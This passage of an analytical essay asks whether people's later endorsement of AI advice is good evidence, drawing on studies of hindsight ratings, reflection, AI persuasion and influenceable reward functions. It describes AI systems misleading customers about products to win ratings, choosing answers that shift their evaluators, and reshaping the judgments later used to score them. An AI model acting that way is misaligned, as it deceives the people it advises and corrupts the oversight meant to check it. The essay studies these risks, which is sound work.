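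Training the chatbot on immediate ratings made the simulated customers steadily more satisfied during training, but their true utility fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none of them had 8K resolution.

The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each version. In ten shopping scenarios, participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

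| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were indistinguishable by their first ratings. Second ratings were higher for the chatbot that had helped people more, by over a point, or about 0.8 standard deviations. First ratings were also less informative when the chatbot had trained on them. They correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight version, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among people who used the chatbot trained on first ratings.

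Participants in this experiment gave both ratings in one session, with no period of reflection in between. Buyers changed their ratings because they had found out whether the product met the requirement. The experiment is good evidence for asking people after they have learned a decisive fact, but it doesn't show that a week of reflection would have helped anyone who still didn't know the television's resolution.

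The participants also knew what counted as a good purchase, because the researchers had given each of them the requirement. Asking how much an insect's pain should count is more like asking what the requirement should be, and simulation can't determine that. A language model could write a plausible account of the foundation a year from now, with insect numbers and satisfied trustees, but their satisfaction would only be the model's prediction of what the real trustees will think.

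Later evidence could still test the factual premises of the advice. If biologists found strong evidence that insects don't feel pain, the advice would lose a premise no matter how the trustees felt about it. A foundation could list such premises when it records the advice and check them separately at the end of the waiting period.

New facts can also make a verdict worse, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could have known. This is called outcome bias. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment on 3,793 British and American adults that covered four biases, including this one. Some participants saw AI advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI support could reduce bias, but how much depended on the AI's design and the type of bias, so prompting people to reflect does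 not reliably reduce bias.

### Asking people weeks after the advice

In a real follow-up, people have to judge the advice without being told the right answer. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran one of the largest such follow-ups for the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

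Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were no less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, and even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it. Giving the AI personal details about the participant raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. These are self-reports, and following advice is not the same as endorsing it, but they suggest that most people will have acted on the advice by the time anyone asks for their verdict.

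In the follow-up, people also rated whether the advice had made them feel better, which is close to the question the trustees would answer. Those who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't. The gap was nearly the same in the hobby group (0.98 points) as among people with a personal problem (1.00), and the two groups' average ratings were indistinguishable. A developer who used this question to score the AI would conclude that its advice about a failing marriage was as valuable as its advice about gardening. Perhaps it was, but people who act on a suggestion may also tend to speak well of it afterwards, whatever it was. Luettgau and colleagues could not randomly assign people to follow advice, and they warn that motivated people may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons, or may report what they think the researchers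 want to hear.

People who had discussed a problem did not report better well-being than the hobby group either. Immediately after the conversation, they scored slightly lower on a combined measure of mood and mental health, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. This is a modest argument for waiting, since a verdict given on the day would have reflected a mood that did not last. But well-being is a poor measure of whether advice is correct, because good career advice can make someone miserable for a month. The researchers checked the AI's advice for harm and filtered out the few dangerous messages, but they did not grade the quality of the rest. Their data therefore can't show whether people think better of good advice than of bad advice after three weeks.

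An advisee who keeps using the AI during the lag may also come to see it differently. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days. Some used a version that had access to their earlier conversations or to details from a survey, and others used a version with neither. Their views of the AI's competence and usefulness changed more from repeated exposure than from personalisation. Every group talked to an AI every day, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of five days passing. But it suggests that a trustee's opinion of the adviser could change over a year for reasons unrelated to insects.

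### More thought without new facts

When people learn no new facts while they wait, any improvement in their verdicts has to come from reflection alone. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether reflection helps. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the Switch version, a person diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, a person shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Each participant judged Switch and one of the other two, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

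The order of the cases made a large difference. People gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it after Push or Drop, a gap of 0.62 standard deviations. When Switch came first, 24% rated Push and Switch alike, compared with 45% when it came second.

Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing the case, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants. The order effect was no smaller among those told to reflect. It was also no smaller among philosophers than among other academics, although the experiment had a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference. Philosophers who specialised in ethics, or who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems, were no less affected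 by order.

Reflection changed people's answers. Of those who reflected, 39% rated the two cases alike, compared with 54% of those who did not. An experimenter who had looked only at whether reflection changed people's judgments might have taken the change for an improvement.

The same participants chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people if nothing is done. The first programme saves 200 for certain, while the second has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The second programme was chosen by 79% of the philosophers when the options described how many people would die, but by only 32% when they described how many would be saved. By the reasoning used earlier for an AI that argues both sides, at least 47% of these philosophers would have answered differently under the other wording. Both wordings describe the same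 programmes, so unless the programmes are equally good, each of those people would be wrong under one of the wordings.

This measure of accuracy is one-sided, since people who answered consistently could be consistently wrong. It also assumes that the wording is irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the suggestion that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make it sensible to prefer the safe programme in that version. They reply that the wording should then have had just as strong an effect when people saw the scenario second, but the effect was weaker.

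A stronger objection is that two minutes is not much time to reflect. Oktar (2023) notes that studies of moral deliberation have often used minimal interventions, short periods and artificial cases, so they may not have tested deliberation fairly. The trustees have a year to consider a problem they care about. It would be wrong to conclude from the trolley experiment that a year of thought can't help them, but the experiment removes one reason to assume it will. Expertise and a deliberate pause seem like obvious protections against irrelevant influences, but neither worked in that experiment.

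Waiting without any task to do appears to have even less effect. In *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, Corral and Rutchick (2023) made some participants wait two minutes between reading a trolley problem and judging it. In two experiments with about 1,000 people each, their judgments did not differ from those of people who answered immediately. The experiments didn't measure whether judgments became more accurate, but if the pause didn't change them, it can't have improved them much.

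Over longer periods judgments do change, often for no apparent reason. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) summarises a study by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who asked people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart. Some judgments shifted, and the researchers found no evidence for any of the three explanations they tested. Rehren's earlier *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found that such changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds in response to reasons.

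Unexplained changes weaken a later endorsement as evidence even if they don't favor either side. If a tenth of verdicts flip at random on the day someone asks, the judges who would otherwise endorse 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice endorse 74% and 34% instead. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement then falls from 2.67 to 2.18, and that of a rejection falls from 3.5 to 2.5. The foundation can recover most of this loss with little effort by asking the trustees three times, some weeks apart, and taking each person's majority answer. If the flips are independent, this cuts the flip rate from 10% to about 3%.

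Asking someone repeatedly won't remove a lasting bias. Bollich, Hill and colleagues measured how college students made moral decisions in their first and final years in *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*. They found considerable rank-order stability, meaning students who scored higher than their classmates at the start mostly still did at the end. A person can waver on a single dilemma and keep the same general outlook for years. A trustee who has always found insects a little ridiculous will probably bring that attitude to both verdicts.

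### Reasons, satisfaction and regret

The trustees would spend a good deal of their year explaining themselves, and this can distort judgment. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who didn't. A second study, in which 243 students chose college courses, produced a similar result. Both studies use expert opinion as a rough measure of accuracy, which is questionable because a person who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has not really made a mistake.

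Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore let people judge their own choices later. They showed 43 students two art posters, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat clinging to a rope. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies. Each student then chose one to take home. Of the 22 students who had given reasons, 14 chose an art poster, compared with 20 of the other 21. When they chose, the students who had given reasons liked their posters at least as much as the others did. But when the researchers telephoned, typically about 25 days later, those students were less satisfied than the others, by roughly half a standard deviation on a combined measure of whether they had kept the poster, hung it up and still liked it.

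Wilson and colleagues suggest that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words. It is easier to say why a cat on a rope is funny than to say what is good about a Monet. The students adopted the opinion that their reasons implied, then gradually returned to their usual taste as the reasons faded. The sample was small, and the effect appeared mostly among students with little education in art, although the difference between them and the other students was not statistically reliable.

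This suggests that the trustees' verdict at the end of an afternoon of argument may differ from the one they would give three weeks later. An argument that multiplies a small chance by an enormous number is very easy to put into words, while a sense that something is wrong with it may not be. The later verdict isn't necessarily better, though. A person's lasting taste is a reasonable standard for a poster on their own wall, but lasting indifference to beetles may be the mistake that good advice would correct. In that case, trustees who returned to indifference would be forgetting the reasons that had corrected it. Wilson and colleagues similarly say that examining one's reasons could be beneficial if the initial feeling is a racial prejudice.

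Later satisfaction also depends on things unrelated to the quality of the choice. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, found that photography students who could still exchange the prints they had kept liked them less than students who could not, which the students did not expect. Similarly, a board that can withdraw its insect grant at any time might be less content with the advice it received than a board that got the same advice but is committed for five years. An auditor comparing their verdicts would need to know which board could withdraw its grant.

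### Meeting the other side

Reading arguments they might not have thought of did change people's judgments in Corral and Rutchick's experiments. Most people think it is acceptable to divert the boxcar in the Switch case. When participants first read a list of arguments against doing so, they rated it less acceptable, by at least a third of a standard deviation in all four experiments (more than 3,600 people in total). Arguments for the usual view had no effect, presumably because people had already thought of them. A list with half the arguments for and half against changed judgments of Switch about as much as a list with only opposing arguments. In the version where a person pushes someone off a footbridge, opposing arguments made no reliable difference in three of the four experiments.

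People who read the opposing arguments and then waited two minutes changed their views more than people who waited first and read the arguments just before answering. The difference was small, and it was clearly reliable only in the last experiment. If this holds over longer periods, the trustees should hear from critics early in the year, so that they have time to think about the criticisms.

Corral and Rutchick describe the shift as a move towards more objective judgment, but their data show only that people moved away from the usual answer, and no one knows whether the usual answer to the Switch case is mistaken. In other experiments, reflection moved people in different directions. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012) reports that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, favoring the action with the best overall outcome, after solving puzzles designed to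 make them reflective. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) reports three experiments in which thinking about reasons made people more responsive to moral rules. Deciding which change was an improvement would require answering the moral question itself.

Another experiment in the 2012 paper comes closer to showing that reflection can improve judgment. Participants read about consensual incest between adult siblings, which most people condemn, along with either a strong or a weak argument for accepting it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one among people who thought for two minutes before answering, but not among people who answered immediately. Akbulut and colleagues describe a related finding by Landes and colleagues (2026) that people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

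For later endorsement to be good evidence, reflection should help people discriminate between arguments in this way. If reflection makes people harder to win over with bad reasons than with good ones, and right advice more often comes with good reasons, then the gap between the endorsement rates for right and wrong advice should widen during the lag. But the incest experiment used only one scenario, and the researchers decided which argument was strong. Telling strong arguments from weak ones also doesn't help people spot a wrong conclusion that comes with an excellent argument, which a capable AI could presumably produce.

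The researchers supplied the arguments in these experiments, and participants could not add to the list or ask who had written it. How far people changed their views therefore depended on which arguments the researchers included and how well they presented them. The trustees' verdict will likewise depend on who chooses the two critics they read.

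## Can the AI shape the reflection that later judges it?

The trustees might well ask the AI to pick the two critics, since it knows the subject and they already use it. During the year they might also ask it what a critic meant, whether the biologist's evidence was sound and what other foundations had decided. The AI could then supply much of the material the trustees later use to judge its advice, even if everyone acts in good faith.

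### Routes from the advice to the verdict

Advice changes which considerations come to mind. Before the AI answered, a trustee who thought about insects might have pictured crop pests or pollination. Afterwards, the trustee thinks of enormous numbers and small probabilities because the AI argued from them. If the AI never mentioned that insects spared from a pesticide may starve instead, the trustees may never consider it, and people rarely notice that a consideration is missing.

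The AI also frames questions. The foundation can fix the wording of the final question before the lag begins, but it can't fix every question the AI asks along the way. If the AI asks a trustee "How many beetles would have to suffer before it mattered as much as one hen?", it prompts the trustee to name a number, and so to accept that some number would be enough. Carlsmith raised the possibility that an AI could foresee the answer to each version of a question. Such an AI in effect picks the answer when it picks the version, so asking people is no longer a neutral way to learn what they think. Carlsmith expects highly capable AIs to predict and control people's responses far better than parents do with children or advertisers do with consumers.

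The AI can also answer the trustees' doubts as they arise. Suppose it can choose from four honest, natural answers to each doubt, and each answer slightly changes a trustee's support for the advice. Suppose also that these effects add up and are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point on a 100-point scale. If the AI picks at random, 30 answers will typically leave the trustee's support within five or six points of where it started. If it always picks the answer most favourable to the advice, support rises by about one point each time, or roughly 31 points in all.

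A reader who checked any one of the AI's answers to the trustees' doubts would find nothing wrong with it. An auditor could look for a pattern by having the AI generate several answers to each doubt and checking whether the ones the trustees received consistently lean one way. But such a pattern wouldn't prove manipulation, since the most favourable answer may be favourable because it contains the best reason.

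Advice can also change what people care about. A trustee who spends a year reading about wounded beetles may start to feel for them, and will then judge the advice based on concerns it helped create.

The AI can also influence the trustees through their colleagues. A trustee who is unsure may ask a biologist or someone at another foundation, and take their agreement as independent support. If that person has discussed insects with the same AI, the trustee may be hearing its argument a second time.

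The AI could even affect what the trustees believe they used to think. In choice-blindness experiments, psychologists secretly alter some of people's survey answers, then show them the altered answers as their own. Many people don't notice, and some go on to defend opinions they never expressed. Researchers studying political attitudes have found that people still leaned towards the false answer a week later, especially if they had argued for it. Something similar could happen if a trustee asked the AI to summarise what the board thought last spring and the summary was slightly wrong. The foundation can easily guard against this by having each trustee write down their view before the advice arrives and reread it before giving a verdict.

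### The paperclip advertisement

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what can go wrong if people's later conclusions guide an AI's behaviour. The report is mainly about getting an AI to reveal what it knows, for instance that someone has tampered with a security camera. An appendix discusses influence so subtle that its victim could not point to any tampering.

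Suppose a brilliant marketer wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement to show you. Five years later, you decide that paperclips are great and devote your time to making them. You look back over your deliberation and can't find anything wrong with it. If an AI's score depends on what you conclude after deliberating, letting you see the advertisement counts as a great success, and the AI has no incentive to warn you.

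The scheme fails because advice can lead to approval in two ways. Developers want the advice to be right and the person to approve because they find good reasons for it on reflection. But the advice can also change the person so that they approve whether or not it was right. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, and the score is the same in both cases. An AI could therefore learn to produce approval without any plan to deceive, because developers keep the variations that people later endorsed.

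Hindsight ratings worked in the *RLHS* shopping experiment because the chatbot could not change whether a television had 8K resolution. But when the question is how much paperclips or insects matter, the AI can change the judgment that is later used to test its advice.

A foresight evaluation avoids this problem. If someone told you beforehand that an advertisement would lead you to spend your life making paperclips, you would refuse to watch it, even without knowing how it worked.

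Christiano and colleagues suggest a related test, which is to average over futures that looked equally good in advance. Before watching this advertisement, you would have been indifferent between it and many others, and almost all the versions of you who saw a different one would still think a world full of paperclips was a bad outcome. Averaging therefore makes the one strange conclusion stand out. The foundation could try a crude version by having the AI prepare 20 conversations about insects that differ only in ways the trustees consider unimportant, and giving each to a different panel. If 19 panels end the year with roughly the views they started with and one wants to spend the whole budget on beetles, the trustees should be suspicious of the conversation that panel had.

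However, an unusual result may also come from unusually good conditions. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad. The average person across all of them would then be mad, and ordinary air would look like the manipulation. They would presume that the average is right unless an argument shows otherwise, for example that one situation most resembles the conditions in which humans have always lived. Philosophy has no obvious equivalent of that argument. The twentieth conversation may have been the only one to contain a decisive new argument, and most good arguments were rare at first.

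### Judges whose views the advice did not change

Feedback is decoupled when the action being evaluated has not affected the evaluator's views. Christiano and colleagues want to separate the human who evaluates a possible world from the humans who live in it, so that an AI can't raise its score by making the inhabitants easy to please. A foresight evaluation is decoupled from the effects of the advice because those effects haven't happened yet. A judge can also be decoupled after the event, like a trustee of another foundation who reads about the decision but hasn't discussed insects with the AI.

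A foresight evaluation can still turn into a hindsight evaluation when the judges don't understand the future they are judging. A world obsessed with paperclips is an easy case because anybody can see that something has gone wrong. But suppose a forecast shows that in ten years the foundation will spend most of its money on soil mites, because of a theory of suffering that nobody has written yet. The trustees in the forecast are calm, articulate and happy with their decision. A judge today can't tell whether they discovered something or an AI talked them into it. If the judge defers to them because they have had ten more years to think, the score again depends on people whose views the AI may have changed.

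The same thing happens if the judge learns about the future mostly from reports that its inhabitants wrote, such as board minutes. In the extreme case, the judge sees only a forecast of the trustees' verdict and copies it. The judge has more evidence if they can also see what the trustees read, whom they consulted and whether they ever heard a serious objection. Christiano and colleagues also propose keeping each step short, so that people judge only a near-future version of themselves.

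The foundation could recruit people who never saw the advice, ask them how much weight insects deserve, and score the AI by how often they agree with it. This removes every effect the AI had on the trustees, including whatever they learned. If the advice rests on a new argument, people who haven't heard the argument may be no more likely to accept the conclusion when it is right than when it is wrong, in which case their agreement would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Training an AI on such a score would teach it to repeat what people already think.

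A compromise is to let these judges read a summary of the argument in someone else's words. That removes the AI's manner, its answers to doubts and a year of familiarity, but keeps its reasons. The judges could still be persuaded by a bad argument whose flaws are hard to find. And if the AI writes the summary, its framing comes back.

### Which self keeps the score?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when an AI can change the preferences by which people score it. The paper extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI takes an action *a* in a state *s*, moves to a new state *s*′ and receives a reward. In the extended model, the reward is *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ), where θ stands for everything about the person that affects the evaluation, including beliefs and emotions as well as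 preferences. The AI's actions can change θ, so developers have to decide which θ to use in the reward.

In the paper's simplest example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently gives them a reward of −100. If the AI shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives them +100 from then on. The table shows the total reward if the AI shows them three times in a row.

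| Who scores the AI | Total for three steps | What the AI does to maximise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | Converts him, if there are at least three steps |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | Converts him, even if there is only one step |

Scoring advice by later endorsement is closest to the last row. Carroll and colleagues say this method is appealing because people's wants and evaluations generally become more refined over time, but that it gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence them, because the earlier self's objections don't count. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is similar, since people rate a response after reading it.

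The later self's approval can be sincere. In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. The AI has learned that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging them to eat better, so it soothes Alice's worries and supports her unhealthy eating. In the end Alice really is satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

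Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that looks desirable. If the AI gives Bob piano lessons that he hates at first and later loves, it has been a good teacher. The mathematics doesn't determine which self to trust, so we can't conclude that the starting self should always be the judge.

If the trustees wrote down their standards before the advice arrived and later judged it by them, the foundation would be using the starting self. The AI would then gain much less by changing what the trustees value. The drawback is what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a client who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and so keeps encouraging those patterns even though he would have come to question them. Likewise, trustees who wrote that an animal matters in proportion to the size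 of its brain would mark down any advice that corrected that mistake. Lock-in is less of a problem if the trustees write down standards of procedure, such as refusing to rely on a claim that nobody has checked independently of the AI, because they could still change their minds about insects.

An AI can have a reason to change someone even when it judges the change by the standards that person started with. Carroll and colleagues use Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will dislike being one if he succeeds. An AI that follows his original ambition will push him into a life he dislikes.

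Developers could instead rely on the judgment of the self that the person would have become without the AI. Nobody can observe that self, but the foundation could approximate it by hearing the advice once and then having the trustees reflect for a year without the AI. The AI could no longer answer their doubts, pick their critics or refresh its argument, although what it said on the first day could still influence them. The drawback is that the AI also couldn't help the trustees think better than they would by themselves. Carroll and colleagues make the same objection to the method in general, since people's views don't always improve when they are left alone.

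The most cautious rule Carroll and colleagues consider allows an AI to act only if every self the person could become would be at least as happy with the result as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, this forbids any action. In the foundation's case, any trustee who might come to think that spending money on insects is absurd would have a veto. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all, and each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They remain fairly hopeful because, even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose preferences change.

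Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. A shorter horizon gives the AI less time to carry out a slow plan and benefit from it, but it also leaves out harms that appear later. For example, clickbait gets clicks today but makes users trust the site less later, and a system that optimizes only for today's clicks doesn't account for that loss of trust.

### How strongly AI moves people, and for how long

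This concern would matter little if people were hard to influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human assigned to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and were paid to research them.

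The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Trustees may therefore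 not notice when the AI's answers to their doubts are wrong.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants, and 2,782 rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A year's wait would therefore remove most of the influence of a single conversation of this kind. It may also remove most of what people learned, because the follow-up can't separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of sheer volume. The participants also had no adviser who could repeat the argument every month. Hackenburg and colleagues think the real-world effects of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to AI.

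Other studies found no such decline, but they stopped sooner. In the best known, Costello and colleagues (2024) used short conversations with ChatGPT to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Belief fell by an average of 20% and did not change significantly over the next two months. The AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so much of the lasting change was presumably an improvement.

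Moral judgments can shift in the same way. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to make harsh judgments milder and mild ones harsher. Among the 47 people who came back after two weeks, the average harsh judgment had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with mild judgments to analyse, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Judgments barely changed when the conversation was related to an act but did not discuss its morality.

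The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the sample is small. People rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, and the researchers conclude from this that people were unaware of its influence. The ratings are weak evidence about awareness, but they do suggest that asking trustees how persuasive they found the AI is a poor way to measure its influence on them.

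An AI may also affect how people reflect, perhaps for the better. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a reflective conversation led by an AI raised intellectual humility by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with a control group. The difference was the same size 14 days later. Humbler trustees would probably listen more carefully to the critics, but they might also give up a sound objection more quickly when the AI had an answer to it.

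### Do people respond to the reasons?

An AI's influence would be less worrying if people changed their minds only when it gave them good reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether they do, using everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then find you could get $300 online. In their first experiment, the same advice swayed the 189 participants equally whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a human with a doctorate in philosophy, though they considered the human more reliable.

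In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI about other problems. It gave half of them sensible answers and the rest absurd ones, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to try daily sessions of interpretive dance. The AI then advised each person either to keep a promise like the one to the uncle or to look after their own interests. People who had seen the absurd answers trusted the AI much less, but there was no detectable difference in how far the two groups followed this advice.

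The third experiment varied the reasons given for the advice. All 663 participants received advice to choose the selfish option, such as taking the $300. One group read plausible reasons, another read a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma, and a third read nonsense about laptops becoming sentient. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and the plausible reasons were no more persuasive. The nonsense moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

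This result is less encouraging than the earlier experiment, in which people who thought for two minutes told a strong argument from a weak one. But those people had to reflect, while these participants judged straight after reading a few sentences. The "good" reasons were also rather obvious, since most people can work out for themselves that an extra $100 is useful. The result can be reconciled with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that more claims persuade more, because four sentences about a laptop leave little room for new information, while a long conversation about policy can contain dozens of facts that people didn't know. In both cases people seem to do little to check the quality of what the AI tells them.

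A second AI that argues against the first would give the trustees considerations that the first left out. But two equally fluent advisers would roughly cancel each other's advantage in volume, whichever of them was right. If each can move people 13 points, trustees who hear both may end up where they started, losing the benefit of good advice along with the harm of bad advice. A capable opponent also makes a well-supported answer look more doubtful than it is. If both advisers run on the same model, they may overlook the same consideration, such as the possibility that the insects will starve.

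Another option is to slow the AI down. Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version to messages of about 50 words, sent after a human-like delay of about 90 seconds. It made around 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. But people felt they had learned less from it, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, which could be a real loss for a trustee who wants to understand the evidence on insect pain.

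### How people rate an AI that misled them

The experiments show what AIs can do when researchers tell them to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It used AI classifiers to find conversations that could leave people with distorted beliefs, or in which people handed over their value judgments or personal decisions to the AI. According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occurred in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where there is rarely an answer to look up.

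The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The ones with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Immediate ratings would therefore push an AI slightly towards such conversations.

People who acted on the AI's words judged them differently depending on how the AI had affected them. Some had sent romantic or family messages that the AI wrote for them, and regretted it when the message led to a quarrel or a rejection. They told the AI "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Approval in cases like these fell below average, according to the technology news site The Decoder. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and apparently acted on them, continued to rate the conversations favourably. Some had ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they took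 for conspirators, and Sharma and colleagues found that most still held the belief.

The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they missed any regret that came later or that the user didn't express to the AI. The classifiers sometimes made mistakes, and people who bother to rate a chatbot may not be typical. Still, the difference is what one would expect from the paperclip argument. People who sent a message that didn't sound like them could still judge it by their own sense of how they talk and learn from an angry reply, whereas people who had accepted a conspiracy theory judged the AI by that theory. The trustees would be closer to the second position, because they will never get an angry reply if they gave insects the wrong weight.

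Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of the AI distorting someone's values. They warn against reading much into this, because their method could count only people who recognised the harm and said so. They compare those who don't recognise it to people who gradually lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. A trustee who hadn't recognised such a distortion by the end of the year would probably endorse the advice.

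## Does an endorsement count if the advice itself produced it?

Good advice changes minds too. Suppose a trustee thought that insects don't matter because they are so small, until the AI pointed out that a large beetle can outweigh a hummingbird, and that the trustee cares about hummingbirds. The trustee gave up the argument from size and a year later endorses the advice. The AI's having caused that endorsement is no reason to distrust it. If the foundation threw out every endorsement that the advice had caused, it would count only those from trustees who would have agreed anyway, and an AI could never get credit for correcting anyone.

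But a cult's recruits also approve of the cult because of what the recruiter did to them. If the foundation wants to count the trustee's endorsement and discount the recruit's, it needs some other difference between them, preferably one it can detect without already knowing how much insects matter.

### Being glad and being right

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel afterwards. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) gives the example of choosing one evening between working on a paper and seeing a film. She concludes that she should work because she will be glad tomorrow if she does. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old could reason the same way about having a baby. She would love the child and be glad she had it, and it would still be a mistake to conclude that she should conceive now.

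Harman suggests that such reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, modelled on van Fraassen's principle for beliefs. According to this principle, people should prefer something now if they reasonably expect that they will later reasonably prefer it, and that they will be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge what is valuable. Harman argues against the principle.

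1. A fourteen-year-old who has decided to conceive can foresee that she will later prefer to have done so.
2. That later preference will be reasonable, because it will come from love for her child.
3. She will not be worse informed by then, or worse at judging what is valuable.
4. If Reflection for Desires is true, she should therefore prefer to conceive now.
5. But she should not prefer this, because things would go much better if she waited.
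6. So Reflection for Desires is false.

Someone could reject premise 2 by arguing that preferring the worse of two outcomes is never reasonable, and that love has distorted the mother's judgment. Harman replies that the mother can admit that waiting would have turned out better without wishing that her child had never existed. Few people would call her unreasonable for feeling this way.

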